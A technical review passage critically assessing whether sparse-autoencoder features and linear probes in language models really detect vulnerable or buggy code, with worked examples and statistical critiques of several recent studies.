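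Templeton and colleagues give two reasons why it is hard to measure how often a feature misses its concept. First, text generated for the test may be biased. Someone writing vulnerable code for a test will probably write a textbook overflow, perhaps with a helpful comment, and a feature's score on textbook overflows may not carry over to real software. Second, a feature may represent something narrower than its examples suggest, so if it doesn't fire on a matching text, the only problem may be that people gave it the wrong name. Their one basic check used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, without any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge feature fired more strongly on average than any other feature. But the Golden Gate Bridge is a single object with a few names, so it is about the easiest concept to test.

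### Labels broader than the feature

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a method that didn't require generating text. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short snippets for each of the four concepts for which Templeton and colleagues had measured specificity, and rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. They kept the snippets that scored at least 9 and counted a feature as detecting the concept if it fired on any token in the snippet, a generous rule. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to test.

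The other three features mostly did not fire. The brain-science feature did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10, and the tourist-attraction feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. Yet both had done well on specificity, since the text that activated them strongly consistently matched their names. Most of the brain-science feature's published examples are people discussing books and courses, which may explain its miss. The name "brain sciences" describes those texts correctly, but it also covers a lot of laboratory writing that looks nothing like them.

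Other features fired on some of the missed snippets, including one that tends to fire on text near the word "brain". A feature for the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet in its group. So a single feature can cover a broad concept, but it may not be the one researchers picked. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, and none of the concepts involved code.

If the same filtering were applied to code and the rating model relied on comments to recognise vulnerable functions, it would discard those with neutral wording and inflate the feature's score. Records of repaired vulnerabilities are a better source of examples.

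Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested feature labels by changing the form of a text while keeping its meaning. The experiment used 300 sentences and dictionaries for the model Gemma 3 27B. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and whose labels described content, so there was already some evidence that each feature followed meaning. Karne then checked whether each feature also fired on an English rewording and on a Serbian translation written in each of Serbian's two alphabets. Fixed rules convert one alphabet into the other, so the two Serbian versions differ only in their letters.

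| Share of cases the feature missed | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Changing the alphabet alone raised the miss rate by nine percentage points at layer 53. This change is a bit like renaming every variable in a program, since it replaces the symbols but keeps the content. Karne suggests that features are most reliable on the forms most common in training data, and Serbian Cyrillic is the rarest form here. The figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between languages, because the selection favoured English and Russian. They also come from only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only on an earlier token would count as a miss. The sentences came from news, children's articles and travel guides, and again included no code.

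### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also miss cases because of feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides a concept among several features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. In code, a general "vulnerable code" feature might split into one for overflows, one for SQL injection and one for security advisories. Each would miss most vulnerabilities, but a researcher who found them all could combine them.

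Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that the sparsity penalty causes it whenever one concept is a special case of another. Suppose, for example, that a model represents "flawed code" by a direction $\mathbf{a}$ and "`strcpy` overflow" by a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{b}$, both of length 1. Every `strcpy` overflow is flawed code, so its activation is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$, while other flawed code has the activation $\mathbf{a}$.

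A tidy dictionary would have one feature for each direction. On a `strcpy` overflow both would fire with a coefficient of 1, and the sparsity penalty would be $2\lambda$. But the dictionary can do better with

$$\mathbf{d}_1=\mathbf{a},\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$$

Now the second feature rebuilds the whole activation by itself, at a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda\approx1.41\lambda$. The first feature only has to stay silent, which it does if its encoder weights are $\mathbf{e}_1=\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ and its offset is zero:

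$$\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{a}=1,\qquad \mathbf{e}_1\cdot(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})=0$$

The "flawed code" feature now fires on flawed code other than `strcpy` overflows. Its top examples would still all be flawed code, so reading them would not reveal the exception.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One feature appeared to fire on words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. Removing this second feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction. They found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser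 ones. No dictionary's first-letter features identified first letters as well as a linear probe did.

These misses differ from ordinary ones because the information is still in the dictionary. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature detects seven of ten words beginning with S and other features account for the remaining three. Likewise, when an unsafe-code feature does not fire on an overflow, a more specific related feature may fire instead.

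Absorption doesn't specifically bias features towards telltale words. If code with warning comments were almost always flawed, a feature for such comments could absorb the "flawed code" direction. The general feature would then fire on flawed code in neutral wording but not on code with the warning comments, which is the reverse of the usual worry. So far absorption has mostly been studied in spelling, and none of these studies measured it on code.

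### Rare concepts

Some concepts have no dictionary feature at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The frequency threshold described earlier helps explain this. That dictionary has only about 12 million features in use, so its threshold is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. Anthropic's July 2024 notes suggest that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary captures, since the model has information about individual coffee shops in San Francisco while the dictionary covers only some neighbourhoods.

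A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other features. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) similarly reports that, in photographs of birds, purple underparts were too rare for the dictionary to learn a feature for them, and that groups of features matched bird attributes better than single features did.

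Unlabelled overflows are probably common taken together, and may well outnumber the labelled ones. If the model represents them all as one concept, they should easily pass the threshold. If it represents an unchecked `strcpy`, a `<=` in place of `<` and a miscalculated length as separate concepts, each might be too rare. Warning comments, by contrast, look much the same whichever flaw they describe.

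### Sensitivity scores from generated text

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity most directly. For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples, ten of the strongest and five others, and trimmed each to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts, and the feature's score is the share of those texts on which it fires.

In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well. Of 1,347 features whose activations were easy to predict from a written description, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. Severe failure was therefore unusual among features that look interpretable, but a good description didn't rule it out.

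Low scores could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their target features with real activating examples and unrelated texts, then rated them without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, so most of the failures are due to the features rather than poor imitations.

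Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in a second collection covering seven types of dictionary. At a given size, dictionaries that used more features per token had higher sensitivity. Splitting and absorption would both produce this pattern, but the study doesn't establish that they cause it. The unsafe-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a dictionary about as large as the largest one here, but the model is much larger, so the feature's sensitivity could be higher or lower.

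The features that matter for vulnerable code probably miss their concept more often than these averages indicate. Tian and colleagues left out any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and a feature for a particular kind of vulnerability could easily be rarer than that. They also left out features that often stopped firing when the examples were cut short. In the widest dictionaries, the two rules together excluded 79% of features. The second rule would exclude a feature that connects a buffer's declaration with a copy thirty lines later, because the shortened example would contain only one of them.

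Code appears in the study only in passing. An example prompt shows a feature that fires on the word "resource", both in C declarations and in a question about Java. A new C function with "resource" in its name is a fair test of that feature, but the feature could score 100% on such tests without responding to anything the code does.

### Inserted words and "reasoning" features

Generated text can show that a feature misses its concept, but finding out whether words alone activate it requires a different test. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary web text, a selection much like the search that produced the unsafe-code feature. They found the tokens on which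 each feature fired most strongly and added a few of them to unrelated passages of web text. The variants included single tokens, short phrases and tokens with their usual preceding words.

They measured the effect by Cohen's $d$, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. The two ends of that range, both from a set of difficult mathematics problems, look like this:

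| Effect of inserted words | Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d \ge 0.8$) | 23 | 63 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6 | 9 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 16 | 18 |
| Negligible | 55 | 10 |

The headline range includes small effects, and it counts each feature by its strongest result across several kinds of insertion, which gave each feature several chances to qualify. In the 14 combinations that the paper tabulates in full, inserting a few words had a large effect on 23% to 66% of the "reasoning" features, which is still a lot.

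Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had not responded to insertion. Gemini wrote texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 features passed, and many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down". Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and finding three of each kind shows that a feature is imperfect but not how often it fails. A useful vulnerability detector might fail the same test.

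The paper also gives a reason to expect features for words. Suppose a text's activation has a cue of size $a$ in one fixed direction and a more varied part of typical total size $b$, spread evenly over $m$ other directions. If a dictionary has one feature for each direction, the sparsity penalty reduces the size of every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a=b=1$, $m=100$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so only about 1% of the varied part's squared size remains.

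A comment saying "unsafe" is plausibly such a cue, and the many ways of mishandling memory are plausibly the varied part. But the argument assumes that the model has no single direction for "flawed". If the model has already recognised the flaw and represents it in one direction, a dictionary can keep that direction as easily as the one for the comment.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a test that needs no inserted text. They calculate how much a small change to each earlier token's input vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ would alter the feature's coefficient $c$, turn the results into shares, and measure how widely those shares are spread:

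$$p_t=\frac{\|\partial c/\partial\mathbf{u}_t\|^2}{\sum_s\|\partial c/\partial\mathbf{u}_s\|^2},\qquad H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

$H$ is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 if 128 tokens share it equally. When a feature that depended on context was paired with one that depended on particular tokens, the contextual feature had the higher $H$ in 73% to 84% of pairs. Lin and colleagues also examined features that help a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Most of the effective features responded to position in the prompt rather than to harmful intent.

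For code, the individual shares would be more useful than $H$ because they would show which tokens a feature depends on. A feature that correctly detects an overflow might have a low $H$ because it depends on just the buffer's size, the copy and the length check. A feature that responds to security vocabulary scattered through a long comment could have a higher $H$.

### Word insertion in code

None of these studies tested a feature for vulnerable code. Besides the "resource" example, code appears only in Lin and colleagues' check that features rank similarly by $H$ on Python, encyclopedia articles and mathematics problems.

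Ma and colleagues' method would be fairly easy to apply here. A researcher would run the unsafe-code feature on flawed functions, list the tokens where it fires most strongly, and insert those tokens into safe functions. The insertions must not change what the program does, so words like "exploit" could go into comments or replace variable names. A risky call such as `strcpy` would need a length check around it, or the safe function might become flawed.

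The insertion test measures the effect of words on safe code, $s_{SW}-s_{SN}$ in the notation of the four-version grid. A large value would show that words are enough to activate the feature, but the feature might also respond to flaws. Measuring that response requires $s_{FN}-s_{SN}$, the difference in score between flawed and safe code with neutral wording. For example, a feature that scored 3 on any flaw and 2 on any alarming comment would seem to be driven by words in the insertion test, even though it responds more strongly to flaws.

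The list of tokens would be informative even before anyone inserted them. If "unsafe" and "attacker" came first, the feature might be responding to those words rather than to the vulnerability. If the closing brace came first, the feature would probably be using information from earlier in the function, since safe functions have closing braces too. In that case, adding an empty pair of braces to a safe function should not activate the feature.

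## Classifiers built on sparse features and tested on labelled bugs

A single feature may miss most of a concept, with related features covering the rest. Several research groups have therefore trained classifiers on many features at once, using code that other people had already labelled as buggy or correct. Bugs that activate none of the features, which would never appear in a list of top-activating examples, count against the classifier. A high score shows that the features carry information correlated with the labels, but not what that information is.

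### Java bugs and a random forest

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* They used published sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features per layer for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma 2B. Their data paired buggy Java functions with their repaired versions.

The researchers put a random 80% of each collection into a training set and kept the rest for testing. For each feature $j$, they computed how much its coefficient $c_j$ differed, on average, between the two versions of a function across the $N$ training pairs:

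$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|c_j(\text{buggy}_i)-c_j(\text{fixed}_i)\right|$$

The researchers kept the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_j$ and trained a random forest on them, repeating this for each layer and for several values of $k$. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree makes a prediction through a series of tests, such as whether a coefficient is above 0.4, and the forest returns the most common prediction.

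| Collection | Pairs | Origin of the bugs | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | real bugs from open-source projects | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
| GitBug-Java | 90 | real bugs from 2023 code histories | 0.89 (Gemma 2B) |
| HumanEval | 162 | bugs inserted on purpose | 0.67 (Gemma 2B) |

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged functions that really are buggy. If $TP$ is the number of buggy functions flagged, $FP$ the number of fixed functions flagged and $FN$ the number of buggy functions missed, then

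$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Half of the functions here are buggy, so a classifier that labels every function buggy gets an F1 of 0.67. The F1 on HumanEval is no higher, although a classifier could also reach 0.67 by correctly labelling two thirds of the buggy functions and two thirds of the bug-free ones.

The GitBug-Java result is far above 0.67, but the test set is a fifth of 90 pairs, or only about 36 functions. An F1 of 0.89 could mean, for example, that the forest correctly flagged 16 of 18 buggy functions and wrongly flagged two others. That would be 32 of 36 functions classified correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 75% to 96%. Trying many layers and values of $k$ may also have inflated the score, since the paper doesn't describe a separate validation set for choosing among them. Still, the best of 50 classifiers that guess at random would typically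 get only about 25 of 36 functions right, so picking the best of many attempts can't explain the whole result.

Gemma 2B's features also beat the baselines on every collection. Some baselines were pretrained networks that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data, which aren't hard to beat when the training set has 144 functions. Others used tf-idf, which represents code only as weighted token counts. Beating tf-idf is more relevant here because it suggests that the features contain information that token counts lack. The strength of this evidence depends on which tokens were counted. If the counts left out punctuation, a repair that changed `<` to `<=` would change the language model's input but not the baseline's.

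### What the forest could have learned

Most of these bugs are functional errors, not security flaws. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a function builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. The repaired version adds the slash only when there is a name.

Feature 6111 of GPT-2 Small is more active around the string concatenations in this function, and Melo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can locate code associated with security risks. But the repaired version also concatenates strings, so a feature for concatenation would fire on both versions and wouldn't show which one has the stray slash.

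The selection formula is likely to pick such features because it takes absolute values. Suppose feature A is higher by 1 in every buggy version, while feature B is higher by 2 in half of the buggy versions and lower by 2 in the other half. Then $\Delta_A=1$ and $\Delta_B=2$, so B ranks first, even though it doesn't indicate which version has the bug. The formula therefore selects features that are sensitive to edits. The random forest must then learn which edits are repairs, and it may do so from a combination of features, none of which tracks bugs by itself.

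The paired data rule out several shortcuts. Each project contributes as many buggy functions as repaired ones, so its characteristic names and coding style can't separate the two groups. Telltale comments are probably rare in the real bugs too, since a programmer who knew about a bug would usually have repaired it. The remaining differences are the things repairs tend to add or remove, such as a null check, an extra condition or a few more lines. A forest could learn a real pattern from these, such as that functions with more checks are more often the repaired ones, without relying on alarming words or understanding the bug.

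A random split can also distort the score if it puts a buggy function in the training set and its repaired version in the test set. The paper describes the split only as random, but its algorithm takes whole pairs as training input, which suggests that the pairs stayed together. A leak like this would probably lower the score anyway, because the two versions have similar coefficients and opposite labels. A forest that had memorised the buggy version would tend to classify the repaired version as buggy too. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026), a later study using linear probes, found that the choice of split shifted its scores by at most 0.055 on a scale where chance is 0.5.

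A more serious problem is that some of the evidence comes from the model's first layer (layer 0). The second worked example uses feature 1987 from layer 0 of Gemma 2B, and the paper's analysis of which features the forests rely on also covers that layer. Features there can detect a certain operator or keyword, but can hardly detect that a condition fails to cover an empty database name. GPT-2 Small's 0.76 on Defects4J also suggests that the classifiers rely on surface patterns, since such a small model has probably learned very little about Java.

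Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect token statistics. They cite Heap and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights and got features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. An untrained model has learned nothing about code, but it still turns different tokens into different activations, and a dictionary can find those differences. One could run the bug experiment on an untrained copy of Gemma 2B. If the forest did nearly as well, its score would depend little on what the model had learned.

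The researchers also tested forests trained on one collection against another, and concluded that the features transfer reasonably well. They measured this by the relative change in F1:

$$\frac{F_1(\text{new collection})-F_1(\text{original collection})}{F_1(\text{original collection})}$$

This measure understates failure. If a random forest has an F1 of 0.76 on the collection it was trained on and then labels every function in the new collection buggy, its F1 falls by only 12%, to 0.67, even though it no longer distinguishes buggy functions from correct ones.

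### Features for languages and safety checks

A later project by the same first author studied security flaws. Its documentation, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code LLMs* (rufimelo99), describes 2,493 pairs of vulnerable and secure code in 14 programming languages. The dictionaries were for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a more capable model than the two above, and were trained only on vulnerable code.

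Feature 1797 turned out to detect the programming language, not the vulnerability. Types of flaw vary by language (buffer overflows are common in C and rare in PHP), so a feature for C can look like a feature for memory errors until someone tests it on code in a single language.

The project also found 12,588 features associated with the secure side of the pairs and only 3,445 with the vulnerable side. It concluded that vulnerability mostly appears as weaker activity in features for defensive constructs. This fits the fact that programmers often repair flaws by adding a check.

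A classifier that flagged any function without a length check would get a perfect score on the four-version grid, regardless of comments and names. But it would miss the version with `<=`, so the test set would also need functions with incorrect checks.

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They had the model Gemma 2 2B classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions, then compared how its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, behaved on the two groups. The five heads that differed most all focused more sharply on particular tokens in safe functions. They call these heads safety detectors and propose that the model classifies code as vulnerable when the heads fail to activate. They point out that an attacker could exploit this by adding a pointless bounds check.

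The researchers' own experiments don't fit this account very well. If the model calls code vulnerable when its safety detectors don't fire, switching one off should make it call more code vulnerable. Instead, when they switched off one of the five, the model became more inclined to call code safe. It still recognised 95% of the safe functions it had previously got right, but only 62% of the vulnerable ones.

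Length could also explain why the heads look like safety detectors, because attention spreads out more over a longer text. The vulnerable functions averaged 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer, against 5,000 to 15,000 for the safe ones. The model's activation for one token has only 2,304 entries, so these counts must add up many tokens, and the vulnerable functions may have been longer.

### Features that predict failed code

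Dictionary features might also predict whether a model's own code will be correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) had Gemma 2 2B solve short Python problems and looked for features that differed between its successes and failures. A feature in layer 19 predicted failures with an F1 of 0.821, while one in layer 16 predicted successes with an F1 of only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no corresponding representation of correctness.

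These scores depend heavily on how often the model fails. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test set of 116 correct and 272 incorrect solutions, and we can use those counts to work out what each feature did.

| | Predicts failure | Predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions flagged | 381 of 388 | 265 of 388 |
| Share of flags that were right | 70% | 36% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.82 | 0.46 |

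The failure feature flags almost every solution, and its F1 is the same as that of always predicting failure. That F1 rises to 0.986 when the model samples its answers more randomly, probably because more of them are wrong. A fairer measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, so the asymmetry between predicting errors and predicting correctness seems to come from the failure rate.

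Tahimic and Cheng's experiment can't show whether a feature recognises flawed code, because they took each activation from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that point, a feature could respond to how difficult the problem looks, but not to a bug in the model's program.

### Signal submersion

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that language models register vulnerabilities internally but fail to report them because information about what the code is for overwhelms the signal in the later layers. They call this "signal submersion".

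To measure it, they take the average activation of vulnerable functions at a given layer and subtract the average for safe ones. They call the result the vulnerability direction, $\mathbf{v}$, and compare its length with that of the average over all functions, $\mathbf{s}$:

$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{vulnerable}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{safe}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{\|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

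In the deeper layers of the four models they examined, $\rho$ was below 5%.

$\rho$ is a poor guide to whether a classifier can find the flaw. Suppose the average activation is $(100, 1)$ for vulnerable functions and $(100, -1)$ for an equal number of safe ones. Then $\mathbf{v}=(0,2)$ and $\mathbf{s}=(100,0)$, so $\rho$ is 2%. If functions within each group hardly vary, the sign of the second coordinate still identifies every vulnerable one, because a classifier's offset cancels the 100 that both groups share.

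The distance between the groups matters relative to the spread within them, which Shan and colleagues also measure. They project each activation onto $\mathbf{v}$, square the distance between the two group averages, and divide by the sum of the two variances. This ratio peaks in the middle layers and then falls, which is much better evidence that the signal fades.

It's less clear what the signal consists of, because a difference of averages also picks up differences in length, project and wording. In the earlier example, where a flaw adds 1 to one coordinate and telltale words add 3 to another, $\mathbf{v}$ would be $(1,3)$ and mostly represent the words. Information about comments could fade in later layers, just as information about flaws could.

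### A dictionary trained with labels

To recover the signal, Shan and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the last token's activation at each layer, with labels as part of the objective:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{share of features active})+\gamma\cdot(\text{classification error})$$

The middle term smoothly approximates the number of active features. Because it doesn't penalise their size, a weak coefficient that passes its threshold keeps its full value. The last term measures how badly a linear classifier on the features predicts the labels. With $\gamma=1$, the classifier's errors change the encoder, and therefore what the features respond to. On one collection, the method raised the signal-to-spread ratio to 12.7 times its previous peak.

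An ordinary dictionary is trained without labels, so a feature in it that separates flawed from safe code reveals something about how the model's activations are organised. SAGE's training objective, by contrast, rewards the creation of features that separate the two groups. Their existence shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels, as a successful probe also would. If warning comments predicted the labels best, training would favour features that detect those comments.

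SAGE therefore can't settle whether a feature like the unsafe-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to flaws. But about 220 of SAGE's features were enough to recover 95% of its peak performance, which is few enough that someone could read the code that activates each one and look for telltale words. The paper doesn't describe what these features respond to.

### Sparse features against a plain probe

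Shan and colleagues also compare SAGE with a linear probe and with the same kind of dictionary trained without the classification term. The classifier on top of that dictionary still needs labels, but the labels don't affect the dictionary's features. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on three collections.

BigVul is an older collection of C and C++ functions, and PrimeVul is a more carefully labelled one. Al Atiiq and colleagues cite a result in which one model's F1 fell from 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul. PreciseBugs covers many languages. The researchers trained on its code from before January 2023 and tested on later code, so it's the closest of the three to a test on unfamiliar data.

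The first number in each cell is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The second is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of vulnerable and safe samples classified correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Classifier | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.42 / 82% | 0.16 / 75% | −0.02 / 50% |
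| Dictionary trained without labels | 0.60 / 77% | 0.18 / 63% | 0.07 / 53% |
| SAGE | 0.75 / 84% | 0.22 / 64% | 0.12 / 57% |

The correlation, which the researchers prefer, improves with each step down the table. But on BigVul, the plain probe has higher balanced accuracy than the dictionary trained without labels, and on PrimeVul it beats both dictionaries by more than ten points.

The measures disagree because the detectors differ in how readily they flag code. On PrimeVul, the probe flags 77% of vulnerable functions and 27% of safe ones, while SAGE flags 32% of vulnerable functions and about 3% of safe ones. The test set has 44 safe functions for each vulnerable one, so the probe's higher false-positive rate greatly lowers its correlation score. Raising the probe's threshold would also reduce its false positives. Comparing AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show whether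 the dictionaries separate vulnerable from safe functions better or whether the difference comes mainly from the choice of threshold.

The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. SAGE examines every layer and uses the one with the clearest signal, but the paper doesn't specify which layer the probe uses. If the probe uses the last layer, part of SAGE's advantage comes from the choice of layer and not from the dictionary.

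No method works well on the newer code in PreciseBugs. The probe is at chance and SAGE is only a little above it, even though the researchers made the task somewhat easier. They cut any file too long for the models to 4,096 tokens centred, where possible, on the lines containing the bug or its repair. A reviewer with a new file wouldn't know where those lines were.

### Robustness across languages

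The robustness tests in *SAGE* vary the programming language and the training settings, but none of them renames identifiers or strips comments. The researchers removed training functions that were at least 75% similar to a test function, disregarding trivial differences. This makes memorised copies less of a concern, but the classifier still saw the original names and comments.

Shan and colleagues regard the language results as proof that SAGE learns universal features of defects rather than memorising syntax. The evidence for this is thin because the training data included the languages in the test, and some test sets are tiny, with six samples each for Kotlin and Swift and 12 for Rust. The researchers advise treating these as case studies.

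Larger test sets also wouldn't rule out that the classifiers rely on telltale words. Programmers write many of their comments and names in English whatever programming language they use, so a feature for the word "unsafe" could work equally well in Java, PHP and Rust.

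## Probes tested on vulnerable functions and their fixes

A classifier that scores functions one at a time can rely on anything that tends to differ between vulnerable and safe functions, including their names, comments, length and project. Several recent studies of linear probes use a stricter test. The researchers run the probe on a vulnerable function and its fixed version, then check whether the vulnerable version scores higher. The share of pairs where it does is the probe's within-pair ranking, which would be 50% for random guessing.

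### What a pair keeps constant

The flawed and safe versions of the `strcpy` function in the four-version grid form such a pair. If both contain the same alarming comment, it tends to raise both scores and does not indicate which version has the flaw. The pair therefore estimates the effect of the flaw, $s_F-s_S$, under whatever wording the programmer used.

Words that the repair adds or removes don't cancel this way. For example, the first line below reads a settings file in Python, but it can also execute code hidden in the file. The second line is the usual repair.

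```python
settings = yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)
settings = yaml.safe_load(text)
```

A probe that responds only to the word "safe" ranks this pair correctly. Repairs also add explanatory comments and constructs such as `if`, `NULL` and `return -1`. A good ranking can therefore still come from telltale words, though these will often be words that suggest safety.

Even words that appear in both versions can affect the ranking if the probe reads an average over all tokens. Suppose a function has $n$ tokens with average activation $\mathbf{c}$, and the repair inserts $m$ tokens with average activation $\mathbf{a}$. If the original tokens keep the same activations, which is only roughly true, the vulnerable version's score exceeds the repaired version's by

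$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{vulnerable}}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{m}{n+m}\,\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}\big)$$

The probe ranks the pair correctly whenever the original code scores higher, on average, than the code the fix inserts. This can happen because the inserted code is a length check and the probe has learned to associate checks with safety. It can also happen because the original code contains an alarming comment, which makes up a smaller share of the fixed version. If the comment takes up 5 of 100 tokens and the fix adds ten neutral ones, the comment's share falls from 5% to 4.5%, and a probe that responds only to such comments ranks the pair correctly.

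A fix that deletes code reverses the comparison, because the probe now has to score the deleted code higher than the code that remains. A probe that responds to flaws should do this, since the deleted code was presumably the problem, but a probe that responds to newly added checks has none to respond to. Fixes of this kind are uncommon, but they are the most revealing test in this literature.

### Python vulnerabilities of unfamiliar types

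Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, used SVEN, a collection of paired functions, to train a probe for each of five open-weight models. The training pairs were Python functions with four types of weakness: SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting (inserting a script into a web page) and path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder). Wiryadi then ran the probes, without retraining, on 234 disclosed Python vulnerabilities of other types. The 147 vulnerabilities whose repair changed a single function give the cleanest comparison.

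| Model | Probe's within-pair ranking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 53–69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66% | 58–74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61% | 53–69% |
| Devstral-Small | 67% | 59–74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 55–71% |

The effect is small but consistent. The test contains none of the four vulnerability types used in training, so a probe can't succeed just by associating a question mark in an SQL query with safe code. Probes for the two Qwen models did better on the training types, ranking 76% and 80% of those pairs correctly, compared with 66% and 69% of all 234 pairs of unfamiliar types. For the other three models, the difference was three points or less.

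A probe that learned general habits of repair would also transfer to unfamiliar types of flaw. Python programmers fix quite different flaws by adding an `if`, raising an error or calling something with "safe", "escape" or "validate" in its name. Wiryadi does not report a tf-idf or length baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 147 pairs a classifier could get right from these habits alone. Function length could also affect the results, because four of the five probes read the largest value that each coordinate reaches anywhere in the function, and extra tokens give each coordinate more chances to reach a high value.

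In preliminary runs, Wiryadi's probes scored at chance on weakness types found mostly in C and C++. Wiryadi leaves open whether the cause is the language, the type of weakness or too few examples. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found a similar but smaller gap between these weakness types and others. They trained a separate probe for each of nine weakness types in SVEN, with about 50 to 150 examples per type, and measured each probe's accuracy on single functions.

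| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers the full prompt | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Probe, model reads only the code | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Probe, model reads the full prompt | 69% | 79% | 82% |

The full prompt names the weakness, describes it, and shows two vulnerable and two secure examples before the code being tested. The prompt is the same for vulnerable and secure code, so it doesn't reveal whether the code is vulnerable, but it does identify the weakness to look for. The 75% figure is therefore more relevant to whether the 14B model registers a flaw without being told about it. Even that figure benefits from the researchers choosing the probe that matched the weakness.

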